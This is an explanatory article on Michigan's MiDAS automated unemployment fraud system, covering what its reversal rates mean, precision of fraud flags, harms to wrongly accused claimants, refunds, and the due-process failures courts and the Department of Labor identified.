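The UIA rechecked 22,427 fraud findings that its computer had made alone and withdrew 93% of them. It is fair to call those findings wrong, even where the claimant owed money, because the state had not established intent.

Three other readings are not fair:

- *93% of the accused owed nothing.* The agency said that most people with reversals had received money they were not entitled to.
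- *93% of all MiDAS fraud findings were wrong.* Applied to all 53,633 cases, that rate would have meant about 50,100 reversals. The agency ended up with about 43,900, from a larger pool.
- *MiDAS got 93% of its cases wrong.* The system handled claims generally, and the review covered only cases that had ended in a fraud finding.

Many accounts also credit the 93% to the wrong body. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that summarizes the plaintiffs' complaint, attributes it to the Auditor General. So do Justia's summary of the appeals court's decision in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of proving harm by automated systems. The 93% came from the UIA's review, which was not finished until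 November 2016, nine months after the Auditor General published the MiDAS audit. The Auditor General's figure was the 8% of fraud findings that judges affirmed.

The mix-up matters because an outside auditor and an agency rechecking its own decisions have different reasons to be lenient or strict. The UIA was under pressure from Congress and the Department of Labor, and it reversed averaged-wage cases by default when employers did not reply, so some people who had committed fraud probably got reversals. But the agency also had little reason to look for errors in its own favor, and some of the findings it upheld may have been wrong. The reversal rate is therefore a better guide to how often the agency lacked proof than to how many claimants were honest.

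### Why a good-looking flag can accuse mostly innocent people

MiDAS was crude, but even a much better system could accuse more honest people than dishonest ones. Three quantities explain why. The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and 200 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 2%. Its flag catches 90% of the fraudulent claims, which is 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, which is 490. Of the 670 flagged claims, 73% are honest, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%.

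The 5% and the 73% are easy to confuse because both describe honest people who get flagged. The 5% is their share of all honest claimants, while the 73% is their share of everyone flagged. The 73% is the relevant figure for an adjudicator reviewing a flagged file.

The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

In the example, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or about 0.27. The same flag would perform very differently if fraud were rarer or more common:

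| Fraudulent claims per 10,000 | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Accuracy is of little use to an agency when fraud is rare. At the 2% base rate, this flag classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 9,800 correctly.

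If the flag caught all 200 fraudulent claims, its precision would rise only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision from 27% to 65%.

An analysis can also assume a level of precision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in SNAP, the federal food-aid program. It assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, even as the share of detectable errors that the AI catches varies from 60% to 100%. In practice, tuning a system to catch more errors often produces more false alarms per real error found.

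The 80% figure may be reasonable for payment errors, which are more common than fraud because they include honest mistakes. Reaching 80% precision for fraud is harder, because in the unemployment example the flag could wrongly pick out only 45 of the 9,800 honest claimants, fewer than one in 200.

If all the findings that survived review were real fraud, the precision of MiDAS's computer-only findings was about 7% in the 2016 batch and 15% in the August 2017 total, both well below the imaginary flag's 27%. Its false-positive rate is unknown because the UIA did not publish the number of honest claims the system checked, but the rate was probably high for MiDAS's broad wage rule.

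There is no evidence on how much fraud MiDAS missed, because every review started from the system's fraud findings or from appeals against them. To estimate missed fraud, the state would have had to investigate a random sample of the claims that MiDAS did not flag.

It is difficult to say whether MiDAS was any better at catching fraud than the process it replaced, because nobody has rechecked the findings that examiners made before it arrived. Between March 2014 and March 2015, MiDAS produced about 27,000 fraud findings, five times the usual number, according to The Hill. That implies about 5,400 in a normal year, or roughly 9,900 over the 22 months when the computer made findings alone. The agency upheld about 18,900 of the unappealed findings from those months, nearly twice as many. This could be a real gain, but MiDAS was also searching six years of old claims, which would raise the count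 even if it were no better at spotting fraud.

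## Who paid for the false accusations?

The people MiDAS wrongly accused paid first, often long after they had stopped drawing benefits. Michigan later refunded about $20.8 million, or roughly $520 a person. By then, some had been through garnishment or bankruptcy.

### What a false finding did to a household

A fraud finding ended benefits on any active claim, but the four claimants left in the 2023 appeal had already finished collecting theirs when the agency accused them. According to the appeals court's opinion on Justia, their losses came months or years later, when the state refused them new benefits, intercepted their tax refunds or garnished their wages.

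Suppose the agency wrongly decides that the warehouse worker in the earlier example hid six weeks of earnings. With the fourfold penalty, she owes $13,920 over $2,784 in benefits that she was entitled to. She has a new job by now and hasn't seen the notices, so she may first learn that something is wrong when her tax refund doesn't arrive. Next, the agency garnishes her wages. At $50 a week, she will need more than five years to pay off the debt, even without the 1% monthly interest.

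Two plaintiffs in the contractor lawsuit say they learned of the fraud findings against them when they lost their tax refunds. Michelle Davison heard from the Internal Revenue Service that the UIA had taken her 2015 refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017, more than two years after the fraud finding. Hyon Pak says he learned of his findings when his federal refund disappeared in 2016, although someone had opened his online account on the day the agency posted them. The agency eventually reversed his findings.

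Refusing a later claim probably does the most harm, because the household has just lost a paycheck. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one plaintiff alleged that she learned of her fraud finding in 2015, when the agency turned down a new claim, and that she was then evicted from her home. This may well be true, but it comes from the complaint, which contains errors elsewhere. For example, it dated Kristen Mendyk's benefits to 2009, when she drew them in 2011 and 2012.

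A fraud label also makes bankruptcy less useful. Bankruptcy can wipe out many debts, but a creditor can object that a debt arose from fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo thought she owed the UIA about $12,000, and her lawyer suggested that she might need to file for bankruptcy. She then checked her credit report and found that she owed almost three times as much. She filed in September 2016. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop her from discharging the debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. About a month later it issued a new decision in her fraud case, as part of the review that the state had agreed to.

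Mendyk and Khadija Cole also went through bankruptcy, each with a lawyer. The refunds returned money the agency had collected, so people who had paid for legal help would have needed another way to recover that cost.

### Kristen Mendyk

Mendyk drew unemployment benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. After an employer objected, the agency investigated her in 2012 and again in 2013. Each time it mailed a questionnaire to an address in Saint Charles, Michigan, that she says she had already left, and she answered neither. In November 2013 and January 2014 the agency issued three fraud findings against her.

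According to the December 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a February 2014 statement demanded $32,748, made up of $9,355 in benefits, $22,702 in penalties and $691.15 in interest. The penalty was about 2.4 times the overpayment, well below the fourfold rate, and it is not clear why.

The agency then seized her tax refunds and garnished her wages, collecting $5,983.71. The opinion gives two date ranges for these seizures, May 2014 to July 2016 and May to July 2014. Meanwhile, several of the agency's letters came back undelivered, including a collection letter for $30,080.

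Mendyk says she learned of the findings only in 2017, when she tried to file another claim. That is hard to reconcile with her December 2016 bankruptcy petition, which listed her debts to the agency. The complaint's date of November 2016 fits better.

Even if she misreported her wages by mistake, as she maintains, she probably owed the $9,355. Only the penalty and the interest on it, more than two-thirds of the bill, would then have been wrongly charged. It is unclear from the opinion whether the $6,793.70 in her settlement included what the agency had already taken. If it did, she paid less than she received in benefits. If it did not, she paid about $12,777, or $3,400 more than the benefits in dispute.

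The amount paid may understate the harm to someone in Mendyk's position. For more than two years, she had a debt of around $30,000 that the agency had never properly established.

### The refunds

In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. Wanda Stokes, who directed its parent agency, had apologized that January. "I really feel horrible about this whole situation," she told the Associated Press, and she suggested that lawmakers consider lowering the penalties.

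The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reported that nearly 40,000 people had been repaid, which gives some official support to the popular figure of 40,000 wrongly accused. The state was still looking for about 500 people who had not claimed their money.

An average refund of $520 is less than a week and a half of benefits at Cole's rate of $362, and it seems very small beside bills that often ran to five figures. The average was probably low because the agency had collected only a small part of what it demanded. The agency may also have kept money from people it thought had been overpaid without committing fraud. It did not publish how much each factor contributed.

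Jennifer Lord, the claimants' lawyer, told Michigan Public (2017) that the $21 million was "a drop in the bucket" and that the state's audited accounts proved it. Earlier that year she had estimated that the state could owe more than $500 million, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawyer to judge*. The penalties collected can't account for that much, because the state account that receives them took in about $138 million in the three years after MiDAS started, some of it from employers. Her estimate must have included something else, such as damages or repaid benefits, and she was suing the state at the time. Still, the accounts give reason to ask where the penalties went.

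### What happened to the penalty money

Repaid benefits go back to the trust fund that pays unemployment claims. Penalties and interest go to a separate account, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group. Gielczyk (2019) traced that account in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, written for the Michigan House of Representatives' fiscal agency. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers who pay their unemployment taxes late. The figures below are in millions of dollars, for fiscal years ending in September.

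| Fiscal year | Money in | Money spent | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2013 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2014 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2016 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2017 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |
| 2018 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

MiDAS made fraud findings on its own during almost all of fiscal years 2014 and 2015. The League blamed the rise in the balance largely on money wrongly collected from workers. The table gives this little support, because revenue was already growing before MiDAS and the state was spending almost nothing from the account. If revenue had stayed at its 2013 level for the next three years, the balance would still have grown by about $66 million, roughly half of the actual increase.

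Revenue above the 2013 level came to about $58 million over those three years. Some of it came from employers and from people who had committed fraud. But employers' payments may have been falling as the economy recovered, which would hide some of the growth in what claimants paid. Gielczyk concluded that the share paid by wrongly accused people is unknown. The $58 million is compatible with Lord's view that the refunds were too small but does not prove it.

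Until 2015, the state could spend the money in the account only on running the UIA. A law passed that year also allowed spending on job training, and the next budget put $15.6 million from the account into a skilled trades program. In fiscal year 2017, the legislature moved $10 million to the state's general fund. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018, money from the account also replaced at least $19.5 million of general-fund spending on training and employment programs. Some of the money came from people who had done nothing wrong, although nobody can tell how much.

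The evidence that this arrangement motivated the agency to find fraud is thin, because the agency spent only about $1.2 million of the $22.7 million available to it from the account in fiscal year 2017. Legislators probably had a stronger incentive, since they could fund programs without raising taxes, but there's no sign that they helped design the fraud rules.

The account is now much smaller, at $35.7 million in September 2025, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audited Financial Statements* (2025). Claimants' penalties and interest brought in under $1 million that year, about 4% of all penalty and interest revenue. Transfers out of the fund fell by $62 million from the year before because there were no large settlements or fines to pay. If the earlier payments included compensation over MiDAS, employers who had paid their taxes late helped cover it.

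### When benefits stop or come late

O'Rourke (2025) argues in *Workers Denied* that an improper denial can cause significant hardship even when the agency later reverses it. She wrote the brief for the National Employment Law Project, a campaign group, but studies of bank records point to the same conclusion.

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, followed 182,000 households with Chase bank accounts that received unemployment benefits by direct deposit in 20 states between 2014 and 2016. Monthly spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6% when the job ended and by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted. When the benefits ran out, it fell by another 12%. People cut back on groceries, medical copayments and drugstore purchases, and spending stayed down for at least five months.

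These households could have anticipated losing their benefits, which ended on a fixed schedule after six months. Someone whose benefits stop because of a mistaken fraud flag gets no such warning. That might make the drop worse, although someone only a few weeks out of work may have more savings left.

Delayed benefits are a closer comparison for a fraud hold. JPMorgan Chase (2020) compared 19,708 households that lost work early in the pandemic by when their first benefits arrived. Households that received benefits soon after losing the job showed no drop in spending relative to people who still had jobs. Among those who waited two months, spending fell by 20%. Each extra week of waiting reduced spending by about 2.25%.

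The study covered only ten states, and it counted all money leaving an account as spending, which can include transfers to another bank. It also took place while Congress was adding $600 a week to benefits. The households in it had fairly steady incomes before the pandemic, so poorer claimants probably did worse.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from California, where a failed computer upgrade in 2013 froze payments to about 211,000 people. Flamang and Kancherla (2024), in *Temporary Shocks, Permanent Impacts*, matched claimants affected by the glitch with similar claimants who were not. On average, the affected group had $825 delayed and waited 34 days to receive all of it. They found work 5.6 weeks sooner than the others, and their first full jobs afterward paid 4.6% more. Five years later, they were still slightly more likely to be employed and earned about $500 more a quarter.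 The researchers argue that long spells out of work damage people's prospects, so a push to find a job early can help them.

This surprising result means we can't assume that every late payment leaves the claimant worse off in the long run. However, the Californians got all their money in about a month, the state told the public that the problem was temporary, and nobody accused them of anything. A person with a $13,920 debt and a fraud finding is in a very different position. The researchers also used state administrative records, which cannot show whether anyone missed a rent payment during those 34 days.

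None of the three studies measured the effect of a false fraud finding. Claimants like Mendyk had their losses after their benefits ended, so the closest comparison would be a study of people with sudden garnishments. The spending studies are more relevant to people whose benefits the agency stopped or held, or whose later claims it refused.

### Did honest people stop claiming?

False accusations might also scare eligible people away from applying. Michigan's recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019, though MiDAS may not be the cause.

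But benefit rules had also tightened. Michigan was one of only three states in Ganong and Noel's sample that paid benefits for less than six months. When benefits run out sooner, more of the unemployed have used theirs up, so the share receiving benefits falls even if every eligible person applies.

By a rough estimate, the wrongly accused people themselves probably can't account for most of the 13 percentage points. About 200,000 people were unemployed in Michigan in 2019, so 13 percentage points is about 26,000 people. Even if a fifth of the 40,000 wrongly accused people were out of work that year, which is surely too many, and none of them claimed benefits, they would account for only 8,000.

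People the agency never accused could also have become afraid to apply after hearing about the scandal from the news or friends. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who were likely to know about the scandal with similar people who were not, and see how many in each group applied for benefits after losing a job. Without such evidence, deterrence is plausible, but its size is unknown.

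### What wrong payments cost

Agencies flag claims because wrong payments also cost people money. An employer's tax rate depends partly on its former workers' claims, so a small firm can pay more tax after an agency wrongly approves just one claim.

Total losses can also be enormous. During the pandemic, Michigan's trust fund fell from $4.6 billion to about $500 million in a year, according to EUP News' *Whitmer signs bill to pour 140m into Michigan unemployment fund* (2022). Employers must pay more whenever the fund is below $2.5 billion. Mass layoffs presumably caused most of the fall, but theft added to the cost of the programs. Bridge Michigan reported that the accounting firm Deloitte estimated the state paid more than $8 billion to potentially fraudulent claims, although most of the benefit money in those years was federal.

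In *Unemployment Trust Fund Deposit, Hold Employers Harmless For State’s Mistakes*, the Michigan Chamber, a business group, argued that because employers pay for the fund, the state should restore what the agency had lost through fraud and improper payments. It backed a deposit of $250 million. The State of Michigan's *Whitmer signs legislation to strengthen Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the smaller bill that became law. The bill totaled $139.8 million and included a deposit in the fund, so taxpayers took on part of the cost.

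This is a fair complaint, and weak checks invite organized theft. A gang that gets one false claim through will try the same thing many more times, unlike an honest claimant who misreads a form. The agency also has trouble recovering money from thieves it can't identify.

Even so, a wrong accusation harms a worker far more than a wrong payment harms the fund. If the agency wrongly pays the warehouse worker $2,784, a fund of $2.5 billion loses about a millionth of its value. Even a shortfall big enough to trigger higher taxes costs each employer a modest amount. In 2026, with the fund above $2.5 billion, the wages on which most employers pay tax fell from $9,500 to $9,000 per worker, a difference of $15 per worker a year for an employer taxed at 3%.

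The fund also can't lose more than it paid out, and it can often recover some of that money from an ordinary claimant's later benefits or tax refunds. If the agency instead wrongly accuses the worker of fraud over the same $2,784, she could owe five times that amount and bear the loss alone. She may also have to fight the case while looking for work.

The threat of organized theft is a good argument for checking identities before the first payment, but a much weaker one for what MiDAS mostly did, which was search old claims by people who really had worked for the employers on file. Fining a landscaper or a cook over wages reported two years earlier does little to stop a gang filing claims today. Faster checks at the start of a claim would protect the fund better, but the pandemic evidence shows that honest claimants suffer if those checks take two months.

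## Which legal protections failed in Michigan?

Federal and state law required Michigan to tell a claimant what it suspected and consider her answer before finding that she had committed fraud. Under MiDAS, the agency often did neither. Claimants could still appeal, and many who did won. But claimants never appealed 62,784 of the fraud findings, and many did not learn of the findings until it was too late to appeal.

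### What the law required

Congress pays states to administer unemployment insurance, and the Social Security Act attaches conditions to the money. Under 42 U.S.C. 503(a)(1), a state must use methods reasonably calculated to pay benefits in full when they are due. Under 503(a)(3), it must offer anyone whose claim it denies a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal.

Federal rules also limit who may decide a claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, a merit employee must gather the facts, adjudicate the issues and determine eligibility. Merit employees are civil servants the state hires on ability, not contractors or political appointees. Michigan law required the UIA to designate representatives to examine claims and "make a determination of the facts". That law was in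 force while the agency was developing MiDAS, and Judge David Lawson thought it clear that software was not a designated representative.

In *Java* (1971), the Supreme Court held that California violated the Social Security Act's requirement to pay benefits "when due" by stopping workers' payments whenever their former employers appealed the decision to grant them. The Court therefore did not need to rule on the Constitution. It also said that both sides must be heard, and the U.S. Department of Labor concludes from this that a state must contact a claimant before it establishes an overpayment.

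The Constitution's Due Process Clause bars a state from taking a person's property without fair procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had cut off welfare payments to people it considered ineligible and offered them a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients were also entitled to notice of the reasons and a chance to confront witnesses and present their case in person.

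*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge had lost his federal disability benefits after a review of a questionnaire and medical reports, without a hearing beforehand, and the Court held that he had received enough process. Its opinion set out three factors that courts still weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help
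- the government's interest, including what the additional safeguard would cost

A fraud finding depends on what a person knew and intended, which makes it closer to *Goldberg* than to *Mathews*. In *Mathews*, the Court stressed that disability decisions rest mainly on medical reports, while welfare decisions often depend on whether someone is telling the truth. Michigan decided cases on questionnaires, as the agency in *Mathews* did, but that agency had told Eldridge its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and had let him reply before it acted.

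The Department of Labor says a state must let a person see and rebut the information against her before deciding that she was overpaid, but does not have to hold a full hearing first.

### The three factors and an automated fraud finding

Lawson described the private interest in the words of *Goldberg*, which referred to a "brutal need" for benefits. That description fits someone whose current payments stop because of a fraud flag better than it fits Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped collecting almost two years before the agency found that she had committed fraud. She stood to lose money she had already spent and a penalty of four times as much, along with her tax refunds and part of her wages. This is still a heavy loss, much of it unrelated to recovering benefits.

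The risk of a mistake was very high. The UIA eventually withdrew 85% of the unappealed findings that its computer had made alone. When the federal appeals court considered this risk in 2019, it relied on the plaintiffs' figure of 93%, which they had wrongly credited to the Auditor General. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, their lawyer conceded in November 2019 that the state had never produced the report they described and that the number came from news stories. The error doesn't help the agency much, since its own final count leads to the same conclusion. The error matters more to the question of what officials knew at the time, because nobody had either figure while MiDAS was making the findings.

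Judging from the agency's review, reaching the claimant or reading the file would probably have prevented the error in more than a fifth of the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. Most of the others involved averaged wages, which the agency could have checked by asking when the person had worked.

On the government's interest, Lawson saw little or no benefit to the UIA in hiding its grounds for suspicion. The agency could have disclosed them by rewording a form.

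Having staff investigate each case would have cost Michigan more than automated findings, but probably less than the $20.8 million it later refunded. If an examiner had spent two hours on each of the 40,195 computer-only findings, the work would have taken about 80,000 hours, or roughly two dozen full-time examiners for the 22 months in which the software made findings alone. At $50 an hour, that would have cost about $4 million. Two hours may be too low for old claims with missing records, but the investigations would have had to cost about five times this estimate to match the refunds.

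### A questionnaire with no accusation

The Supreme Court held in *In re Gault* (1967), the case of a boy Arizona had sent to a state institution, that notice must set out the alleged misconduct "with particularity". In 1981 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan applied the same idea to a government contractor, holding that phrases such as "billing irregularities" and "lack of integrity" did not tell the company enough about why it was losing its contract.

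The only reason given on Form 1713, the MiDAS questionnaire, was a "question of eligibility and/or qualification", and the form included no warning that failing to respond would count as fraud.

The earlier form gave much clearer notice. In September 2012 the agency mailed Hyon Pak this older questionnaire, which warned him that his employer had supplied "sufficient documentation to prove an overpayment, which will result in misrepresentation (FRAUD)". He could also see that the employer had reported him for failing to come to work. He sent back written explanations within two days. Lawson dismissed Pak's claim partly because Pak had known what the accusation was and had answered it. The agency later withdrew its fraud findings against him, so clear notice does not guarantee a correct decision.

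The state officials in the lawsuit argued that the MiDAS forms were adequate because each plaintiff had testified that nothing in them was confusing. Lawson replied that although the plaintiffs had understood the words, this did not mean they knew why the agency suspected them.

The officials also quoted an April 2016 audit in which the Auditor General had called most of the agency's form letters "clear and comprehensive". This audit, listed as *Claimant Services* in the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016*, was separate from the one on MiDAS two months earlier. Lawson found that the officials had taken the phrase out of context, as it covered all of the agency's correspondence. On fraud cases, the auditors had reported a "material condition", their term for a problem serious enough to impair the management of a program. They concluded that the agency needed to give claimants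 the facts and reasoning behind its suspicions. They also thought it should gather more information before making a fraud finding, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Claimants received one clear explanation, in the first of the two determination notices, which gave the reason for the overpayment. Lawson considered that notice adequate, but by the time claimants received it, the agency had already decided the case and demanded the money.

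### Notices that did not arrive

A notice must also have a reasonable chance of reaching the person. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Supreme Court asked whether someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might have chosen the same method of notice.

Posting a message in an online account passes that test while a claim is active, because the claimant has to certify every two weeks, but it works badly afterwards. Drawing on the February 2016 audit, the Michigan AFL-CIO complained that the messages often went out six months or more after the person had gone back to work. Associated Press (2017) reported that claimants who sued in state court alleged that the agency had posted its questions in online accounts, where the account holders never saw them.

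Cahoo bears some of the responsibility for missing the agency's notices. She had chosen to receive them electronically and understood that she was supposed to check her email and her account. She admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails and had not read the letters in her account, because she was not seeking benefits after 2013. But she could not have told from the agency's generic email that she might end up owing about $35,000. By the time it found fraud, the agency also had reason to think she was working again, because its notice recorded that she had since met a $4,344 earnings requirement.

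When asked whether she had read the documents, Cahoo testified, "I may not have read it. I honestly don't know." Lawson therefore left for trial the question of how the faulty notices had affected her. The complaints about wording and delivery are hard to combine in an individual case, because a claimant misled by what the form left out must have opened it, and so will struggle to argue that it never arrived. Lawson found it ironic that the defendants were the ones presenting evidence that the plaintiffs had probably seen the notices. Whether or not Cahoo read them, the agency did not tell her what it thought she had done until after it had found her guilty.

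Michelle Davison received her notices by mail, and the sequence in her case is easier to judge:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 8, 2014 | The agency mailed the questionnaire to her address in Flint. |
| October 22 | It mailed a notice to the same address that she was ineligible for benefits. |
| November 11 | The notice came back as undeliverable. |
| December 29 | She called the agency and gave it a new address. |
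| January 15, 2015 | The agency mailed a fraud finding to the new address, with a bill for $6,222 in benefits and $740 in penalties. |

Davison had agreed to keep her address up to date, and someone often checked her online account during this period, so she may have seen the questionnaire there. But the agency knew from November 11 that its mail was not reaching her, and from December 29 it knew where to write instead. It then had 17 days to resend the questionnaire before it found fraud. Employees' names appear beside nearly every entry in her file, so people, as well as the automated system, missed this chance.

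The Supreme Court had already settled the law on returned mail in *Jones v. Flowers* (2006). Arkansas had sold a man's house over unpaid taxes after its letters to him came back unclaimed, and the Court held that a state that learns its notice has failed must take further reasonable steps if any are available. In Davison's case, the agency only had to mail the form again.

Her experience was not unusual. In the April 2016 audit, the Auditor General found that the agency repeatedly sent notices to wrong addresses even after letters had come back, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016). The agency agreed with the findings and said it had made changes.

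In 2017 the U.S. Department of Labor explained what it considers a reasonable attempt to contact a claimant. States should try email or telephone if they have those details, and they must document their attempts. They may need to confirm a claimant's contact details, particularly if they are investigating after her benefit year has ended. Michigan's search of old claims through MiDAS consisted largely of such cases.

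### What silence could prove

Claimants had only 10 or 14 days to answer the questionnaire. A 1988 law sets a default of 30 days when states match claims against the federal new-hire directory, but a state may set a shorter period by statute or regulation. The consequences of missing the deadline were a bigger problem than its length.

Under the Department's guidance, a claimant's failure to respond can justify stopping current payments but cannot prove that earlier ones were wrong. Cahoo was no longer drawing benefits, so the agency had to rely on the evidence it already held, mainly her former employer's statement that she had quit. If the statement was true, she might not have been entitled to the money, but it could not show that she had lied. The agency would have needed to compare it with what she had reported about leaving the job and decide whether any difference was deliberate. The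 logic tree skipped these steps and produced a finding of intent because she had not answered.

The Department also requires states to contact a claimant again whenever her account conflicts with information from another source, explain the conflict, and let her respond. A mismatch between her weekly reports and an employer's wage record is such a conflict, so the default rule cut off contact in the cases where the agency most needed it.

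The agency had a reasonable concern about cases in which nobody replies. UIA spokesman Ken Silfven cited federal timeliness rules. "We eventually have to make a decision," he said, according to WDET's public radio report *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. Timeliness is a weak defense in Cahoo's case, because more than a year passed between her questionnaire and the fraud finding. The agency also could have closed her case without finding fraud. If the employer's information was good enough to show an overpayment, the agency could have asked her to repay the benefits without adding the fourfold penalty.

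### Thirty days to appeal

The state officials' best argument was that every claimant could have a full hearing before an administrative law judge, which made up for any defects in the earlier notices. Collection did not begin until the 30-day appeal period had passed, so claimants who had already finished drawing benefits could have a hearing before the state took any money.

The federal appeals court rejected the argument that a later hearing was enough, because the plaintiffs had alleged that the agency ended benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud. A later hearing does not cure a loss caused by the state's standard procedure, as opposed to an employee's unauthorized mistake. This reasoning works best for people with active claims. For the others, a hearing helped only if they knew about the finding, and many claimants learned what they owed only after the deadline because of errors in the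 agency's notices.

The notices didn't mention that claimants could appeal late for good cause, so someone who found out about her debt from a missing tax refund would have had no reason to think she could still appeal. Davison appealed late anyway and won. In its October 2015 guidance, the Department told states that a notice must include information on whether the claimant can get an extension.

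The time limits favored the agency:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The agency finds that an old claim was fraudulent | 6 years |
| The claimant answers the questionnaire | 10 or 14 days |
| The claimant appeals | 30 days, or longer for good cause |
| The agency reopens its own decision | 1 year, according to Silfven |

Under these limits, the agency could accuse someone over a claim she had largely forgotten, and the finding could become permanent a year later.

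Claimants should have received another warning before they lost a federal tax refund. Federal rules give a worker 60 days to present evidence that she does not owe the debt, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Protecting Workers Caught in the Rush to Recoup* (2015). If the state used the addresses it had on file, this notice would not have reached claimants either.

Claimants who reached a judge often did well. Carolyn Hayes of Ypsilanti told WDET that nobody from the agency came to her hearing and that the judge ruled she had not committed fraud. Daniel Di Gregorio, a crane operator, faced a demand for $33,000. In February 2016 administrative law judge Stephen Goldstein threw out all the allegations against him because the agency had not specified them. Goldstein wrote that the agency had violated "the most rudimentary demands of due process of law". Di Gregorio's wife, Shirl,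 told the Detroit Free Press that the agency sent another demand weeks later, for $6,000. Di Gregorio said he might have found a way to pay the first demand if she had not led the fight against it. The newspaper did not establish whether the second demand concerned the same claims.

### Objections inside the agency

A lawyer's objection is a weaker safeguard than a hearing, but it can prevent errors before they affect anyone. Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who ran the UIA's policy unit, testified that the agency ignored his objections to the fraud logic trees. His account is plausible, and Lawson accepted that he had raised the concern.

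New forms went from a drafting team to the legal department, then to Geskey and finally to the director. Geskey conceded that he had not personally checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient, and he had not reviewed the legality of income spreading either. Susan Easton, whose team wrote the forms, could not recall any discussion of whether they gave claimants due process, or making any changes to them between 2013 and 2017.

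Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director, testified that the agency had known as early as 2013 or 2014 that the forms might be deficient. The forms listed her as the authorizing official, and Lawson found no sign that she had tried to change them. Complaints from staff did lead her to shut off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but by then the software had been making them for 22 months.

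### The Department of Labor intervenes

Federal oversight also came late. The Department began reviewing the UIA's practices around 2015. On September 4, 2015, a Department official emailed Moffet-Massey that every fraud determination requires a complete investigation, including a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system".

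The agency had turned off automatic fraud findings the month before, but Moffet-Massey still defended them. She replied on September 11 that staff had "spent countless hours combing through" federal manuals and had found no substantive limit on when automatic determinations were appropriate. Geskey drafted a similar response for her, even though he had opposed the logic trees. The agency may have defended the abandoned practice because a concession would have cast doubt on tens of thousands of earlier findings.

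The rules already required the UIA to investigate and hear from the claimant, and a program that turned a missing answer into a finding of intent did neither. The Department therefore had the better argument on substance, but the UIA had a point about the wording of the rules. Moffet-Massey later said that nobody had used automatic determinations in this way before, so staff had no reason to think they were prohibited. The Department described its next letter as a reminder of existing requirements, but the passages it quoted from older guidance concern investigations, notices and hearings, not software.

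The U.S. Department of Labor sent Unemployment Insurance Program Letter 1-16 to all states on October 1, 2015. The letter barred automated systems from making fraud findings. It also barred them from finding overpayments without staff input, a rule the Department relaxed slightly in 2017. States must give claimants written notice of the facts and legal basis for a decision, the possible penalties and how to appeal. They must also tell claimants accused of fraud that they can have a representative, present evidence, and subpoena witnesses and records. The Department does not certify vendors' products, so each state is responsible for making sure its software complies.

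In November 2015, the Department formally found that Michigan's automatic fraud determinations had violated federal requirements. It also found that the agency's notices and requests for information did not always state the issue clearly, and so did not meet the Social Security Act's requirement to pay benefits when due.

The findings did not immediately help people whose appeal deadlines had passed. Michigan risked losing $100 million in federal funds if it did not reopen the old cases, WDET reported in 2016. Silfven answered that state law barred the agency from re-examining cases more than a year old, insisted that there was "nothing wrong with the system", and blamed inaccurate information from employers. Labor officials replied that the one-year limit did not apply because Michigan had been violating federal law in making the findings. The agency then began the review that led to most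 of the reversals.

In January 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) committed to reviewing the remaining computer-flagged fraud cases (State of Michigan, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). According to the announcement, trained staff now made the determination in every fraud case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

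## What did the courts and the legislature do about it?

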